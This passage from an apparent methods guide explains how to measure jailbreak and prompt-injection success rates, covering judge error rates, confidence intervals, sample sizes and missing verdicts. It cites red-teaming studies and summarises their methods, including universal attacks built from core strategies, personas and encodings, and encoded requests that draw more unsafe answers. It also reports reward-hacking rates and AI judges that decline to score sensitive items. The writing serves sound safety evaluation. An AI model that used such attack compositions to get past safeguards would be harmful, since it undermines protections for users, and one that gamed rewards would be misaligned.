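In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a set of responses for comparing judges. They sent 660 attack prompts to GPT-4o mini, discarded the explicit refusals, and labelled 330 of the other responses, 73 as successes and 257 as failures. They tested ten judges on this set, including two versions of their own judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* later used the same set to test six judges. Most of the error rates in the table are calculated from the accuracy, precision and related measures in the two studies. The last column shows the ASR each judge would give for these responses, of which 22% are real successes.

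| Judge | Study | TPR | FPR | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailMeter | Huang and colleagues | 95% | 1.9% | 22% |
| JADES | *An Empirical Measurement* | 92% | 3.9% | 23% |
| StrongREJECT with Qwen3.8-27B | *An Empirical Measurement* | 89% | 5.8% | 24% |
| StrongREJECT with GPT-4o mini | Huang and colleagues | 26% | about 3% | 8% |
| JailbreakBench | *An Empirical Measurement* | 75% | 11.7% | 26% |
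| HarmBench's trained classifier | Huang and colleagues | 85% | 21.0% | 35% |
| JailbreakRadar | Huang and colleagues | 99% | 90.7% | 92% |
| Refusal phrases plus Llama Guard | Huang and colleagues | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The judge in the last row never reported a success, but it still classified 78% of the responses correctly because 78% were failures. HarmBench's classifier found most of the real successes and classified 80% of the responses correctly, so accuracy alone hardly distinguishes the two judges.

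StrongREJECT appears twice because two studies applied it with different language models. It found about a quarter of the successes with GPT-4o mini and nearly nine in ten with a version of Qwen3.8-27B. The studies also used different temperatures for the judge, so the model may not account for the whole difference. Still, a judge's error rates clearly depend on the instructions, the model and the settings together. Someone who uses the instructions with a new model, as Nguyen and colleagues did with Qwen3-30B, can't rely on the original accuracy checks.

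Whether a verdict counts as a false positive also depends on the definition of success. For this set, Huang and colleagues counted only a clear and complete answer to the original question as a success. JailbreakRadar's criteria also accept partial, indirect or fictionalised information, so some of its 233 false positives may be correct by its own definition. A tester who wants to know whether a model gives away any harmful detail might reasonably prefer the looser definition, but the resulting ASR isn't comparable with one based on the stricter definition.

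The ranking at the top is less certain than it looks, because the team that made JailMeter also made the labels and used the same definition of success for both. When *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* ran most of the judges with the same language model, JailMeter ranked below both JADES and StrongREJECT. JADES breaks a request into smaller questions, scores the response on each, and combines the scores. It also did best on another set of 400 responses, with an FPR of 5.8%, although that set came from the team that created JADES. Its good results on the two sets are stronger evidence together than either is alone, but both sets are in English and fairly small.

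### Validating a judge by model and by attack

Anyone comparing two models or two attacks needs to know the judge's errors on each. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately by model and by attack. If the comparison involves a baseline, the judge also needs to be checked on the plain responses.

The basic procedure is to draw a random sample of responses from each condition and have people label them against a written definition of success. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting whether the labellers knew which model or attack produced each response, and how they settled disagreements. It is better to hide the source, because knowing it could influence their verdicts. More than one person should label at least some of the responses. For MLCommons, nine reviewers labelled the same 40 responses, with a reliability of 0.88 for the final verdict, and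 one person labelled the rest.

When successes are rare, a purely random sample may contain too few of them to estimate the TPR. The tester can instead sample the judge's "successes" and "failures" separately and estimate the true rate directly. Suppose the judge marks 270 of 1,000 encoded responses as successes. The tester labels 100 of these and finds that 33 are real, then labels 100 of the other 730 and finds one real success that the judge missed. The estimated number of real successes is 270 × 0.33 + 730 × 0.01, or about 96, which is a rate of 9.6%. This method doesn't rely on an error rate measured on a different mix of responses. Its weak point is the second sample, where finding one more missed success would add 7.3 successes to the estimate.

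A judge's total can also be right when some of its individual verdicts are wrong. If it marks ten failures as successes and misses ten real successes, the ASR doesn't change. Liu and colleagues report that their own judge came within 3.5 points of the human rate for every combination of attack and model, much closer than the other judges. But similar rates don't establish that it agreed with the students on individual responses. To check that, the tester has to compare the verdicts one by one.

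Nguyen and colleagues also recommend running the judge twice on the same responses, and again after changes that shouldn't matter, such as different formatting. This checks whether the judge is consistent, but a consistent judge can still be wrong. For a best-of-K rate, false alarms accumulate across the K attempts, so the tester should also validate the verdict for the whole request.

All this takes a lot of labelling. MLCommons' 859 labelled responses, spread evenly over ten attacks and twelve models, come to about 86 per attack, 72 per model and seven for each combination of the two. Seven labels can't distinguish an FPR of 5% from one of 20%. A tester with a limited budget would do better to compare fewer models and attacks, and to use the labels on the conditions whose difference she intends to report.

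## What a thousand attacks and a few dozen requests can show

Even if a judge never made a mistake, chance could still reverse a comparison of success rates. The risk depends on how many attacks and requests the test includes. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks on each of four models for its AI Security Leaderboard, but each attack's success rate in a given subject area comes from at most 72 requests.

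Timm and colleagues built the attacks from 67 parts, most of them adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 are core strategies, which carry the harmful request, and the rest are additions such as a persona, an encoding or a follow-up message. A program generated 1,000 attacks, each combining one core strategy with randomly chosen additions, and used each core strategy about equally often. The team then looked for "universal" attacks, which succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber).

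They found 63 universal attacks on Grok 4.5, 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

### An interval for each count

Another 1,000 random combinations would have given somewhat different counts. Timm and colleagues express this uncertainty with the Wilson interval, a type of confidence interval for a share. For k successes in n trials, with p = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs from centre − half-width to centre + half-width, where:

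centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = [z / (1 + z²/n)] × √[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]

The centre is roughly the success rate with two successes and two failures added to the data, which pulls it slightly towards 50%. For Grok 4.5, p is 6.3%, the centre is 6.5% and the half-width is 1.5 points.

| Model | Universal attacks in 1,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 5.0% to 8.0% |
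| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 1.1% to 2.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0% to 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0% to 0.4% |

The intervals for Grok and Gemini don't overlap with each other or with the interval for the two models with no universal attacks, so sampling variation is a poor explanation for these differences.

### What a zero shows

When k is zero, the upper limit of the Wilson interval simplifies to z²/(n + z²), which is 3.84/1,003.84, or 0.38%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, estimates the limit as 3/n, or 0.3% here. If 0.3% of the combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. The shortcut gives a smaller upper limit because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side.

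Timm and colleagues calculate that their parts can form over 100 million different attacks. If all of these were equally likely to be drawn, finding no universal attacks in a sample of 1,000 would still be compatible with about 380,000 existing.

The limit also applies only to attackers who combine these parts at random. An experienced member of the team built another 500 attacks from the same parts, choosing the additions that tend to work. Of these, 385 (77%) were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 (46%) on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random combinations. None of the 500 was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which is probably better evidence of their strength than finding none among the 1,000 random attacks. But the formula can't give a limit on what other experts would find, because one person chose these attacks instead of drawing them at random.

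Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses, though they say these attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. In their test, an attack that worked on 60% of requests in every domain would also have counted as a failure.

A result of zero for both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also doesn't mean that they are equally secure. Suppose 0.05% of random combinations are universal on one model and 0.0001% on another. Universal combinations are 500 times as common on the first model, but a test of 1,000 random combinations would still miss them all about 61% of the time. The same test would almost never find one on the second model.

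Timm and colleagues also use the rule of three to estimate costs. For any domain in which they found no universal attack, they state with 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find one, if one exists. Where they did find universal attacks on Grok 4.5, the estimates are $102 to $206. The $14,200 figure depends on the size of the test as well as the strength of the model, because a test with more attacks and no successes would have produced a higher figure for the same model. An attacker who doesn't choose attacks at random may also pay much less.

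### Seventy-two requests and a 75% threshold

Running 1,500 attacks on all 360 requests and four models would have cost too much, so the team screened the attacks first. In each domain, an attack had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests, then on at least 12 of 24 new ones. The team tested the attacks that passed both rounds on all 72 requests in the domain and counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on at least 54.

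The early rounds lose few good attacks. One that truly works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing the first round and a better than 99% chance of passing the second. The final round is much less certain:

| True success rate | Chance of at least 54 successes in 72 |
|---|---|
| 60% | under 1% |
| 70% | 21% |
| 75% | 56% |
| 80% | 88% |

An attack that succeeds on 54 of 72 requests has a Wilson interval of 64% to 84%. To be 95% confident that an attack's true rate is above 75%, a tester would need to see at least 61 successes out of 72. In their appendix on costs, Timm and colleagues assume that an attacker would test 103 requests before trusting an attack, which is more than their leaderboard had. Testing that many gives an 80% chance of recognising an attack with a true rate of 85% and only a 5% chance of wrongly accepting one with a true rate of 75%.

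Errors at the threshold don't necessarily cancel out. If 100 attacks had a true rate of 70% and 20 had a true rate of 80%, about 21 of the weaker ones would pass and only two or three of the stronger ones would fail. The count of universal attacks would then be too high by almost 20. (Each attack also has five domains in which it could pass by luck.)

The judge's errors, by contrast, make the measured success rate too low. People on the team labelled 400 responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, the predecessor of Grok 4.5. After a review of the disagreements, 58 of the 206 responses that the judge had marked as failures were found to be successes, and 6 of the 194 it had marked as successes were found to be failures. If those shares apply to an attack that the judge scores at 75%, the attack's true success rate is about 80%.

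This doesn't make it likely that chance produced the gap between 63 and 0, but it does mean that a list of the 63 attacks would wrongly include some attacks and omit others.

### Attacks that share parts

With 23 core strategies and 1,000 attacks, about 43 attacks share each strategy. If a model has learned to recognise one strategy, most of the 43 attacks that use it will probably fail together.

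This matters little if Timm and colleagues want to know what share of all the combinations of these 67 parts would work, because they drew the combinations at random, so the Wilson interval is about right. But a reader may want to know how the model would handle comparable attacks built on other core strategies. It matters more then, because the test contains 23 groups of related attacks, which carry less information than 1,000 unrelated ones.

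Statisticians describe the similarity within groups with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two attacks from the same group are no more alike in their results than any other two, and 1 if every group succeeds or fails as a whole. For N results in groups of m, the equivalent number of independent results is:

effective number = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Timm and colleagues don't report ρ for their core strategies. If ρ were only 0.1, their 1,000 attacks would carry as much information as about 190 independent ones. The interval for Grok 4.5 would widen from 5–8% to about 4–11%, and the upper limit for a model with no universal attacks would rise from 0.4% to 2%.

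The team did allow for shared parts when estimating costs, since ten versions of one trick leave a model less exposed than ten different tricks do. They define the overlap between two attacks as the number of parts they share divided by the number that appear in either, ignoring any part common to every attack. If ten equally good attacks all overlap by 0.5, they count as 10²/(10 + 90 × 0.5), or 1.8 distinct attacks, where 90 is the number of ordered pairs. The estimated cost of finding a universal attack then rises by a factor of 10/1.8, or 5.5.

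### Intervals that are too narrow

Many evaluations that report an interval use a simpler formula than Wilson's:

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

This formula relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. The approximation is poor when there are few results or the rate is near 0% or 100%. For 0 successes in 1,000, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, even though 1,000 failures don't prove that no attack can work. For 2 successes in 50, it gives −1.4% to 9.4%, while Wilson's formula gives 1.1% to 13.5%.

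Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how much this matters. They drew 100 true success rates evenly from 0% to 100%. For each rate they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions, and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. This share, called the coverage, should be 95% for a 95% interval. With 100 questions, the simple formula's coverage was 92.5%, and it did worse in smaller tests. The Wilson interval came close to 95% coverage even in small tests, as did a Bayesian interval that treats all true rates as equally likely before the test. The Clopper-Pearson interval was wider than necessary.

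The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over all possible rates. It can be much larger near zero, where attack success rates on well-defended models often fall. If the true rate is 2% and a tester sends 50 requests, she will see no successes 36% of the time. Each time, the simple formula will give her an interval of zero width that misses the true rate, so its coverage is about 64%. Wilson's coverage is 92%, which is still a little low.

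Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran further simulations to choose the default methods for evalstats, a free program for analysing AI evaluations. For tests with fewer than 100 items, he also recommends the Wilson interval for a single rate. He warns against the bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly draws new samples from the data to see how much the result varies. If a small sample contains no rare successes, the new samples won't contain any either. When he used the bootstrap on paired yes-or-no results, such as the same requests with and without an attack, no version reached the intended coverage, even with 100 pairs.

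For paired results, Arawjo found that a simple interval formula by Bonett and Price had better coverage in the worst cases than the Bayesian method Bowyer and colleagues had proposed, and was much faster to compute. Either would improve on common practice. Arawjo cites a review in which only 16% of more than 400 papers on AI benchmarks reported any statistics.

### How many requests a comparison needs

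Nguyen and colleagues originally measured a 64% success rate for the rewriting attack on Vicuna-7B, or 32 of 50 requests. The Wilson interval is 50% to 76%, so the attack may work on anywhere from half to three quarters of such requests. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) argues that this much uncertainty prevents reliable comparisons throughout the field. It reports that the usual sets of harmful requests contain only 100 to 500, and that researchers often test on a subset, sometimes of as few as 40. Even with 150 requests, 75 successes would give an interval of 42% to 58%.

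Before running a test, a researcher can calculate how many requests it needs. She has to choose the smallest difference worth finding and two error rates. One is the chance of declaring a difference when there is none, which is usually 5%. The other is the chance of missing a real difference of the chosen size. The chance of detecting it is called the power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If p₁ and p₂ are the true rates and p̄ is their average, the number of requests for each rate is:

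n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

| True rates | Requests needed for each |
|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 42 |
| 30% and 50% | 93 |
| 30% and 40% | 356 |
| 30% and 35% | 1,377 |

Halving the difference between the two rates roughly quadruples the number of requests needed. The numbers in this table apply when the two rates come from separate sets of requests. Using the same requests for both usually reduces the number needed.

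With 50 requests on each side, a test has only an 18% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 30% and 40%. It is also likely to exaggerate any difference it does detect, because the measured rates must differ by about 19 points to be statistically significant. If researchers publish only significant results, a true difference of 10 points will appear in print as about 19 points or more.

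A 2024 study by Guan and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1 refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than earlier leading models. Beyer and colleagues estimated the underlying counts by measuring a published chart, then compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 313 harmful prompts, o1 responded correctly to 274 and Claude to 247. If the two models were equally safe, a gap this large would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if it is below 0.05. On 250 harmless prompts, the scores were 232 and 222, with a p-value of 0.12. The public data therefore supported the claim about harmful requests but not the one about harmless requests. When people judged the responses to the harmful prompts, the scores became 92% and 90%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant, with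 a p-value of 0.38.

Beyer and colleagues accept the original study's overall conclusions because it also used larger internal sets. They also acknowledge that small sets have advantages. Some attacks need hundreds of thousands of queries for each request, so requiring every study to use thousands of requests would exclude most universities. A test of 50 requests is enough to show that a new attack works if it raises the success rate from 5% to 90%, but it is too small to reliably rank two attacks that score 60% and 70%.

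### Testing only the requests that changed

Suppose a paired test has 50 requests, and the attack turns 12 refusals into answers and 4 answers into refusals. The other 34 requests have the same outcome with and without the attack. The success rate has risen by 8 in 50, or 16 percentage points.

The 34 unchanged requests give no evidence about whether the attack helps or hurts. If the attack had no effect, each of the 16 changed requests would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like the toss of a coin. The p-value is the chance that 16 tosses split at least as unevenly as 12 to 4:

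p = 2 × (1,820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1) / 65,536 = 0.077

The numbers in brackets count the ways of getting 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 heads, and 65,536 is the number of possible sequences. The 2 allows for an equally uneven split in the other direction. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time, even though a rise of 16 points looks substantial.

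Now suppose the attack had turned 8 refusals into answers and no answers into refusals. The rise is again 16 points, but the p-value is 2/256, or 0.008. The totals with and without the attack could be identical in the two cases, so a reader who has only the totals can't run the test. This is another reason to publish the four counts of a paired test.

Statisticians consider the exact test slightly too cautious for small samples. Arawjo recommends a variant, the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. For a split of 12 and 4, it gives a p-value of 0.049, just below the usual 0.05 threshold. Testers should choose between the two tests before seeing the data, because otherwise they could run both and report whichever result they prefer.

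An interval is more informative than either p-value. The Bonett-Price formula adds one to each count of changed requests and two to the total. With c requests gained and b lost out of n, let g = (c + 1)/(n + 2) and h = (b + 1)/(n + 2). The interval is:

(g − h) ± 1.96 × √[(g + h − (g − h)²) / (n + 2)]

If an attack gains 12 harmful answers and loses 4, the confidence interval runs from just below zero to 31 points, so the attack may do nothing or may add 30 harmful answers per hundred requests.

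McNemar's test also works for two models that receive the same requests. o1 and Claude received the same 250 harmless prompts, on which o1 made 18 mistakes and Claude made 28. Beyer and colleagues compared them with a test for separate samples, which gave a p-value of 0.12. If Claude made all of o1's mistakes and ten more, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.002. If the models never made a mistake on the same prompt, it gives about 0.18. The chart that Beyer and colleagues measured shows only totals, so their result doesn't settle whether the public data supported the claim about harmless prompts.

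### Why repeats don't replace requests

A tester with 50 requests can send each one ten times and report a rate based on 500 responses. But if a model has refused a request nine times, it will probably refuse it the tenth time too, so she learns little from the tenth response.

The formula for attacks with shared parts applies here as well. The groups are now the ten responses to each request, and ρ measures how strongly the outcome depends on the request. If ρ is 0.5, the effective number of responses is:

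500 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 91

For a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. The tester would have reported 4 points if she had treated the 500 responses as independent. More repeats would hardly help, because the effective number of responses can never exceed 50/0.5, or 100. Sending 500 different requests once each would have given her the 4-point margin with the same number of responses.

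This calculation assumes she wants to draw conclusions about requests of a certain kind. If she cares only about these 50 requests, for example because she is checking whether a new version of the model does better on the same test, repeats do reduce the error. The margin is then about 3 points.

A simple way to avoid overstating the evidence is to calculate one success rate for each request and treat the 50 rates as the data, though 50 is still a small sample. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tests with groups of related questions, and found that intervals based on the central limit theorem had the wrong coverage in small tests even after the standard correction for grouping.

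Repeats are necessary when the tester wants a best-of-K rate, but the sample size is still the number of requests. In their baseline test, Timm and colleagues tried each of 360 plain requests ten times. The provider's interface for Claude Fable 5 blocked them all, which gives a rate of zero with an upper limit of about 1%. Counting all 3,600 responses as the sample would have put the limit at 0.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered one request, which is not distinguishable from zero. Grok 4.5 answered 7 of the 36 requests in its worst group, which gives an interval of 10% to 35%. Grok clearly answers some of these requests without an attack, but its baseline for that group is very uncertain.

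### Two models at 2.3% and 2.5%

Small differences matter most at the top of a ranking, where several good models have similar scores. Gray Swan, an AI security company, compares models on 17 benchmarks in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. One benchmark covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model has to process, such as a web page or email. According to iAfrica, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best. Attackers compromised them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time "within 15 attacks". Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%.

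The phrase "within 15 attacks" suggests a best-of-15 rate. If the 15 attacks were independent and equally likely to succeed, 2.3% would correspond to about 0.16% per attack. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the same two figures as attack success rates but omits the 15 attacks, so readers could easily mistake them for single-attempt rates and compare them with actual single-attempt rates.

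Neither article gives the number of prompt-injection scenarios, so readers can't calculate an interval for either model. If both percentages are simple shares of the same number of scenarios, there must be at least 353, the smallest number that gives both 2.3% and 2.5% after rounding. With 353 scenarios, the attackers would have succeeded in 8 against one model and 9 against the other, so the order of the two models would depend on a single scenario. The intervals would be roughly 1.2% to 4.4% and 1.3% to 4.8%. Detecting a true difference between 2.3% and 2.5% with 80% power would take about 92,000 scenarios per model.

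The tracker's results on reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a high score without doing the task, come from 25 scenarios. The lowest rate is 0.8%, for GPT-6.2 Astra. One failure in 25 would be 4%, so Gray Swan must have run the scenarios more than once or given partial scores. Either way, 25 scenarios are a small sample of the situations in which a model might cheat. A model that never cheated in them could still have a true rate of up to 13%. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 62.8%, is far too large for chance to explain, but chance might explain the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Anthropic models that scored 4.1%.

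The lack of a significant difference between Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon doesn't show that they are equally resistant to prompt injection, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference. If attackers compromise each of two models in 5 of 200 scenarios, the measured difference is zero, but its 95% interval runs from about −3 to +3 points, so one model's true rate could be more than twice the other's.

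To show that two rates are practically equal, a tester has to choose the largest difference she would ignore before collecting data, and then collect enough for the whole interval to fall within that margin. For rates of about 2.4% and a margin of 1 percentage point, she would need at least 1,800 scenarios per model, even if the two measured rates were identical. That margin is also generous for rates this low, because models with true rates of 2% and 3% would count as equal even though attacks would succeed 50% more often against the second.

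## Runs that yield no usable result

A confidence interval for a success rate assumes that every run was judged a success or a failure. Some runs get no valid verdict because the provider's filter stops the request, the model returns an empty message, or the judge declines to score the answer. A recorded run without a valid verdict is called an unusable trace. Unusable traces are a separate problem from wrong verdicts, and a judge's error rates don't measure them. The tester has to decide whether to count these runs in the denominator, and that choice can change the success rate by more than the attack does.

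### Outcomes of the attack and faults of the test

| What happened | What it usually is | What to do with the run |
|---|---|---|
| The provider blocked the request | An outcome: the safeguards held | Keep it as a failed attack and report the number of blocks |
| The response is empty | Unclear: a silent filter, a model that stopped at once, or a lost connection | Rerun connection errors and keep the rest as unknown |
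| The response stops at the length limit | A fault of the test | Rerun every condition with a higher limit |
| The encoded text is corrupt | A fault of the test | Leave it out, repair the text and send it again |
| One of the agent's tools crashed | A fault of the test, unless the attack caused the crash | Rerun it, and keep it as unknown if the crash recurs |
| The judge declined, or a panel of judges split | A fault of the measurement, often linked to the content | Keep it as unknown until a person has read the response |
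| The judge's verdict is unreadable | A fault of the measurement | Run the judge again, then treat it as unknown |

Whether a blocked request counts as an outcome depends on what is being estimated. Timm and colleagues set out to measure whether a provider's defences and the model's training together prevent harmful answers, so they count a blocked request as a failed attack. The 360 blocked plain requests to Claude Fable 5 are therefore failures, as they would be for an attacker using the service. But if the question is what the model would do if a request got past the filter, those results are missing, and the rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. Because the team reported the blocks, readers can use the result for either purpose.

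Empty responses are harder to classify. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent 9,415 Chinese requests to each of four models, and three of the 37,660 responses were empty. They counted these as safe refusals because an empty message contains no harmful help. The rule makes no difference with only three cases, but if 10 of 50 encoded requests came back empty, it would count ten refusals when the server might have failed to handle the unusual characters.

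Length limits can unintentionally favour one model or condition. Developers set the limit in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and models divide text into tokens differently. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, compared five Portuguese-language models and found that a limit of 512 tokens cut off up to 32% of responses. They doubled the limit and regenerated the responses of all five models, including the models that had rarely reached it. Encoded answers also usually need more tokens than plain ones, so in a test of encodings, a single limit can remove more harmful content from the encoded condition.

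When a model acts as an agent, using tools such as email or a file system, a run can also fail because a tool stops working. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using recorded runs. It cuts each recording off just before a risky decision and asks the model to write only its next thought and action, so no live tool can crash. However, this measures only one decision, so it misses how early mistakes in a run can lead to later ones.

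### A judge that declined a quarter of its cases

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether 25 AI judges give the same verdict when someone rewords their instructions. The study wasn't about attacks, but the rewording plays the same role as the attack in a jailbreak test, since everything else stays the same. In one task, the judge read two passages about COVID-19 and picked the one more relevant to a question. Each judge saw 250 items, with the passages in both orders and the instructions in two wordings, for a total of 1,000 calls per judge.

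Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 249 of those calls and gave unreadable answers to another 168, leaving 583 verdicts. Claude Opus 4.7 declined about 5% of the same prompts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. Counting Sonnet's refusals as format errors would give it a format error rate of 41.7%. Among the calls it didn't decline, the rate is 22.4%.

This mistake is easy to make because providers label refusals differently. One returns "refusal" as the reason for stopping, while others return "content_filter" or "SAFETY". A program that checks for only one label will miss every refusal from providers that use a different one and record it as something else.

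Bellibatlu and colleagues counted an unreadable answer as a disagreement between the two wordings, because the judge had completed a response. They left refusals out of the main score. Counting a refusal as a disagreement would imply that the judge had given two conflicting verdicts when it had given at most one. Treating refusal as a third kind of verdict would be worse, since a judge that refused every call would then score as perfectly consistent.

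Leaving out the declined calls means the three Claude judges are scored on different items, and Sonnet's set has fewer sensitive passages because it declined some of them. To check whether this mattered, Bellibatlu and colleagues recalculated the effect of rewording using only the 187 items that all three judges had answered under both wordings. No judge's result changed by as much as one percentage point.

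That check deals with differences between judges, but it can't rule out bias from the manipulation itself. If rewording the instructions changes whether a judge answers, the cases answered under one wording will differ from those answered under the other. The published totals suggest that this rarely happened with Sonnet's refusals. Of its 500 pairs of calls, 130 contained at least one refusal. Sonnet refused 249 times in total, so it must have declined both wordings in 119 of those pairs and only one wording in the other 11. Its refusals therefore depended much more on the passage than on the wording.

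Unreadable answers made up 32.7% of responses under one wording and 12.2% under the other, perhaps because two of the five instruction templates didn't clearly restrict the judge to a single letter. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore didn't treat Sonnet's result on this task as evidence about wording.

An attack can change how many verdicts are lost much more than a change of wording does. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 40 of 100 requests, whether the requests are in plain text or encoded, and it encodes its answers to the encoded ones. The judge declines to score half of the harmful plain-text answers, but it scores all the encoded answers because it doesn't recognise them as sensitive. Every verdict it gives is correct. If the tester drops the declined cases, the plain-text rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%, and the encoded rate is 40%. The attack then appears to raise the success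 rate by 15 points, although it has no effect.

### How worst-case bounds work

Worst-case bounds show how far the missing verdicts could change a result. The tester first counts every missing run as a failure, then counts every one as a success. For s successes and m missing verdicts in n runs:

lowest possible rate = s/n

highest possible rate = (s + m)/n

The distance between them is always m/n, the share of runs without a verdict.

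Suppose a tester sends 50 requests in encoded form. Ten runs are unusable, and 24 of the other 40 succeed. If she drops the ten unusable runs, the success rate is 60%. If she counts them all as failures, it is 24 out of 50, or 48%, and if she counts them all as successes, it is 34 out of 50, or 68%. When she sends the same 50 requests without encoding, every run is usable and 25 succeed, or 50%.

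| | Encoded rate | Plain rate | Effect of the encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing runs dropped | 60% | 50% | +10 points |
| All missing runs fail | 48% | 50% | −2 points |
| All missing runs succeed | 68% | 50% | +18 points |

These data aren't enough to tell whether the encoding helps or hinders the attacker. If the plain condition had missing runs too, the range would be wider, because the lowest possible effect is the lowest possible encoded rate minus the highest possible plain rate. With 25 successes, 20 failures and 5 missing runs in the plain condition, the effect could be from −12 to +18 points.

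Bellibatlu and colleagues put the share of Sonnet's pairs with matching verdicts between 48.6% and 74.6%. The range spans 26 points because 130 of the 500 pairs are missing. They consider it wide, but prefer publishing it to a single figure that depends on an assumption nobody can check. Even if all 130 missing pairs had matched, Sonnet would have been less consistent on this task than Haiku, whose verdicts matched in 93% of pairs. This is partly because unreadable answers count as mismatches.

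For best-of-K rates, a request with a confirmed success counts as a success even if other attempts lack a verdict, so a request is unknown only if it has no success and at least one missing verdict. But more attempts mean more chances for a verdict to be missing. If 5% of attempts go missing independently, a request that never succeeds has a 40% chance of at least one missing verdict in ten attempts, which raises the highest possible success rate.

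### Fewer runs and selective loss

Losing runs causes two problems, and collecting more data of the same kind reduces only the first, which is a smaller sample. With 30 successes in 50 runs, the Wilson interval is 46% to 72%. If ten runs are lost and 24 of the remaining 40 succeed, the interval is 45% to 74%, about three percentage points wider.

The second problem is selective loss. If successful runs are more likely to go missing than failed ones, or the reverse, the estimate shifts. In the example, the 60% could be as much as 12 points too high or 8 points too low. A test ten times as large, with 240 successes, 160 failures and 100 missing runs, would have a much narrower confidence interval but the same bounds of 48% and 68%. These bounds do not account for sampling noise. Wilson intervals around the two extremes of the smaller test together span 35% to 79%.

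A paired analysis can make selective loss harder to see, because software for paired data often drops a request from both conditions if either result is missing. Suppose the model answered nine of the ten missing requests when asked plainly, but only 16 of the other 40. On the 40 complete pairs, the rates are 40% plain and 60% encoded, an effect of 20 points. Across all 50 requests, the effect can't exceed 18 points, even if the model would have answered all ten missing requests when encoded. The 20-point effect is correct for the 40 remaining requests, but the model refuses most of those when asked plainly.

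### Missing verdicts in recent evaluations

The Chinese benchmark lost more responses from some kinds of request than from others. Yang and colleagues sent 538 plain requests and 8,877 versions transformed by 21 methods. They labelled each response safe, unsafe or disputed, using several AI judges and expert checks on samples, and left the disputed ones out of their rates. Only 465 of the 37,660 responses (1.2%) were disputed, but all of them came from transformed requests. Two methods produced 365 of them, one that encodes the request and one that asks for an encoded answer.

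| Requests | Safe | Unsafe | Disputed | Unsafe rate without disputed | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2,113 | 39 | 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Encoded request | 607 | 319 | 150 | 34% | 30% to 44% |
| Encoded answer | 1,750 | 187 | 215 | 10% | 9% to 19% |
| Other 19 methods | 25,646 | 6,534 | 100 | 20% | 20% to 21% |

The bounds in the table follow from the published counts. They clearly show that encoded requests drew more unsafe answers than plain ones, although the two sets of requests aren't identical. The ranking of the methods is less certain. Asking for an encoded answer has the third-lowest unsafe rate of the 21 methods without the disputed cases, but it would have the ninth-highest if all 215 of its disputed answers were unsafe. Whether this attack is weak therefore depends on what those answers contain.

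Yang and colleagues also used the labelled responses to test seven automatic judges, some of which gave outputs that could not be parsed as a verdict. On the transformed requests, NeMo Guard produced 625 such outputs and WildGuard 119, while four of the seven judges produced none. The researchers excluded these outputs and reported how many valid verdicts each judge gave, which shows that the judges' scores are based on slightly different sets of responses.

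In the Portuguese study, the loss went unnoticed for longer. Menezes and colleagues used Claude to score answers from 1 to 10 on a general test that includes six safety items. Claude declined to score two of the six, regardless of the answer's content or which model wrote it. The interface returns such a refusal as a normal response, so a program that checks only for errors misses it. The average therefore included only four of the six safety items. The researchers searched their records and found the same gap in all eight earlier reports that had used this test. They now print the number of scored items beside every average and list the judge's refusals.

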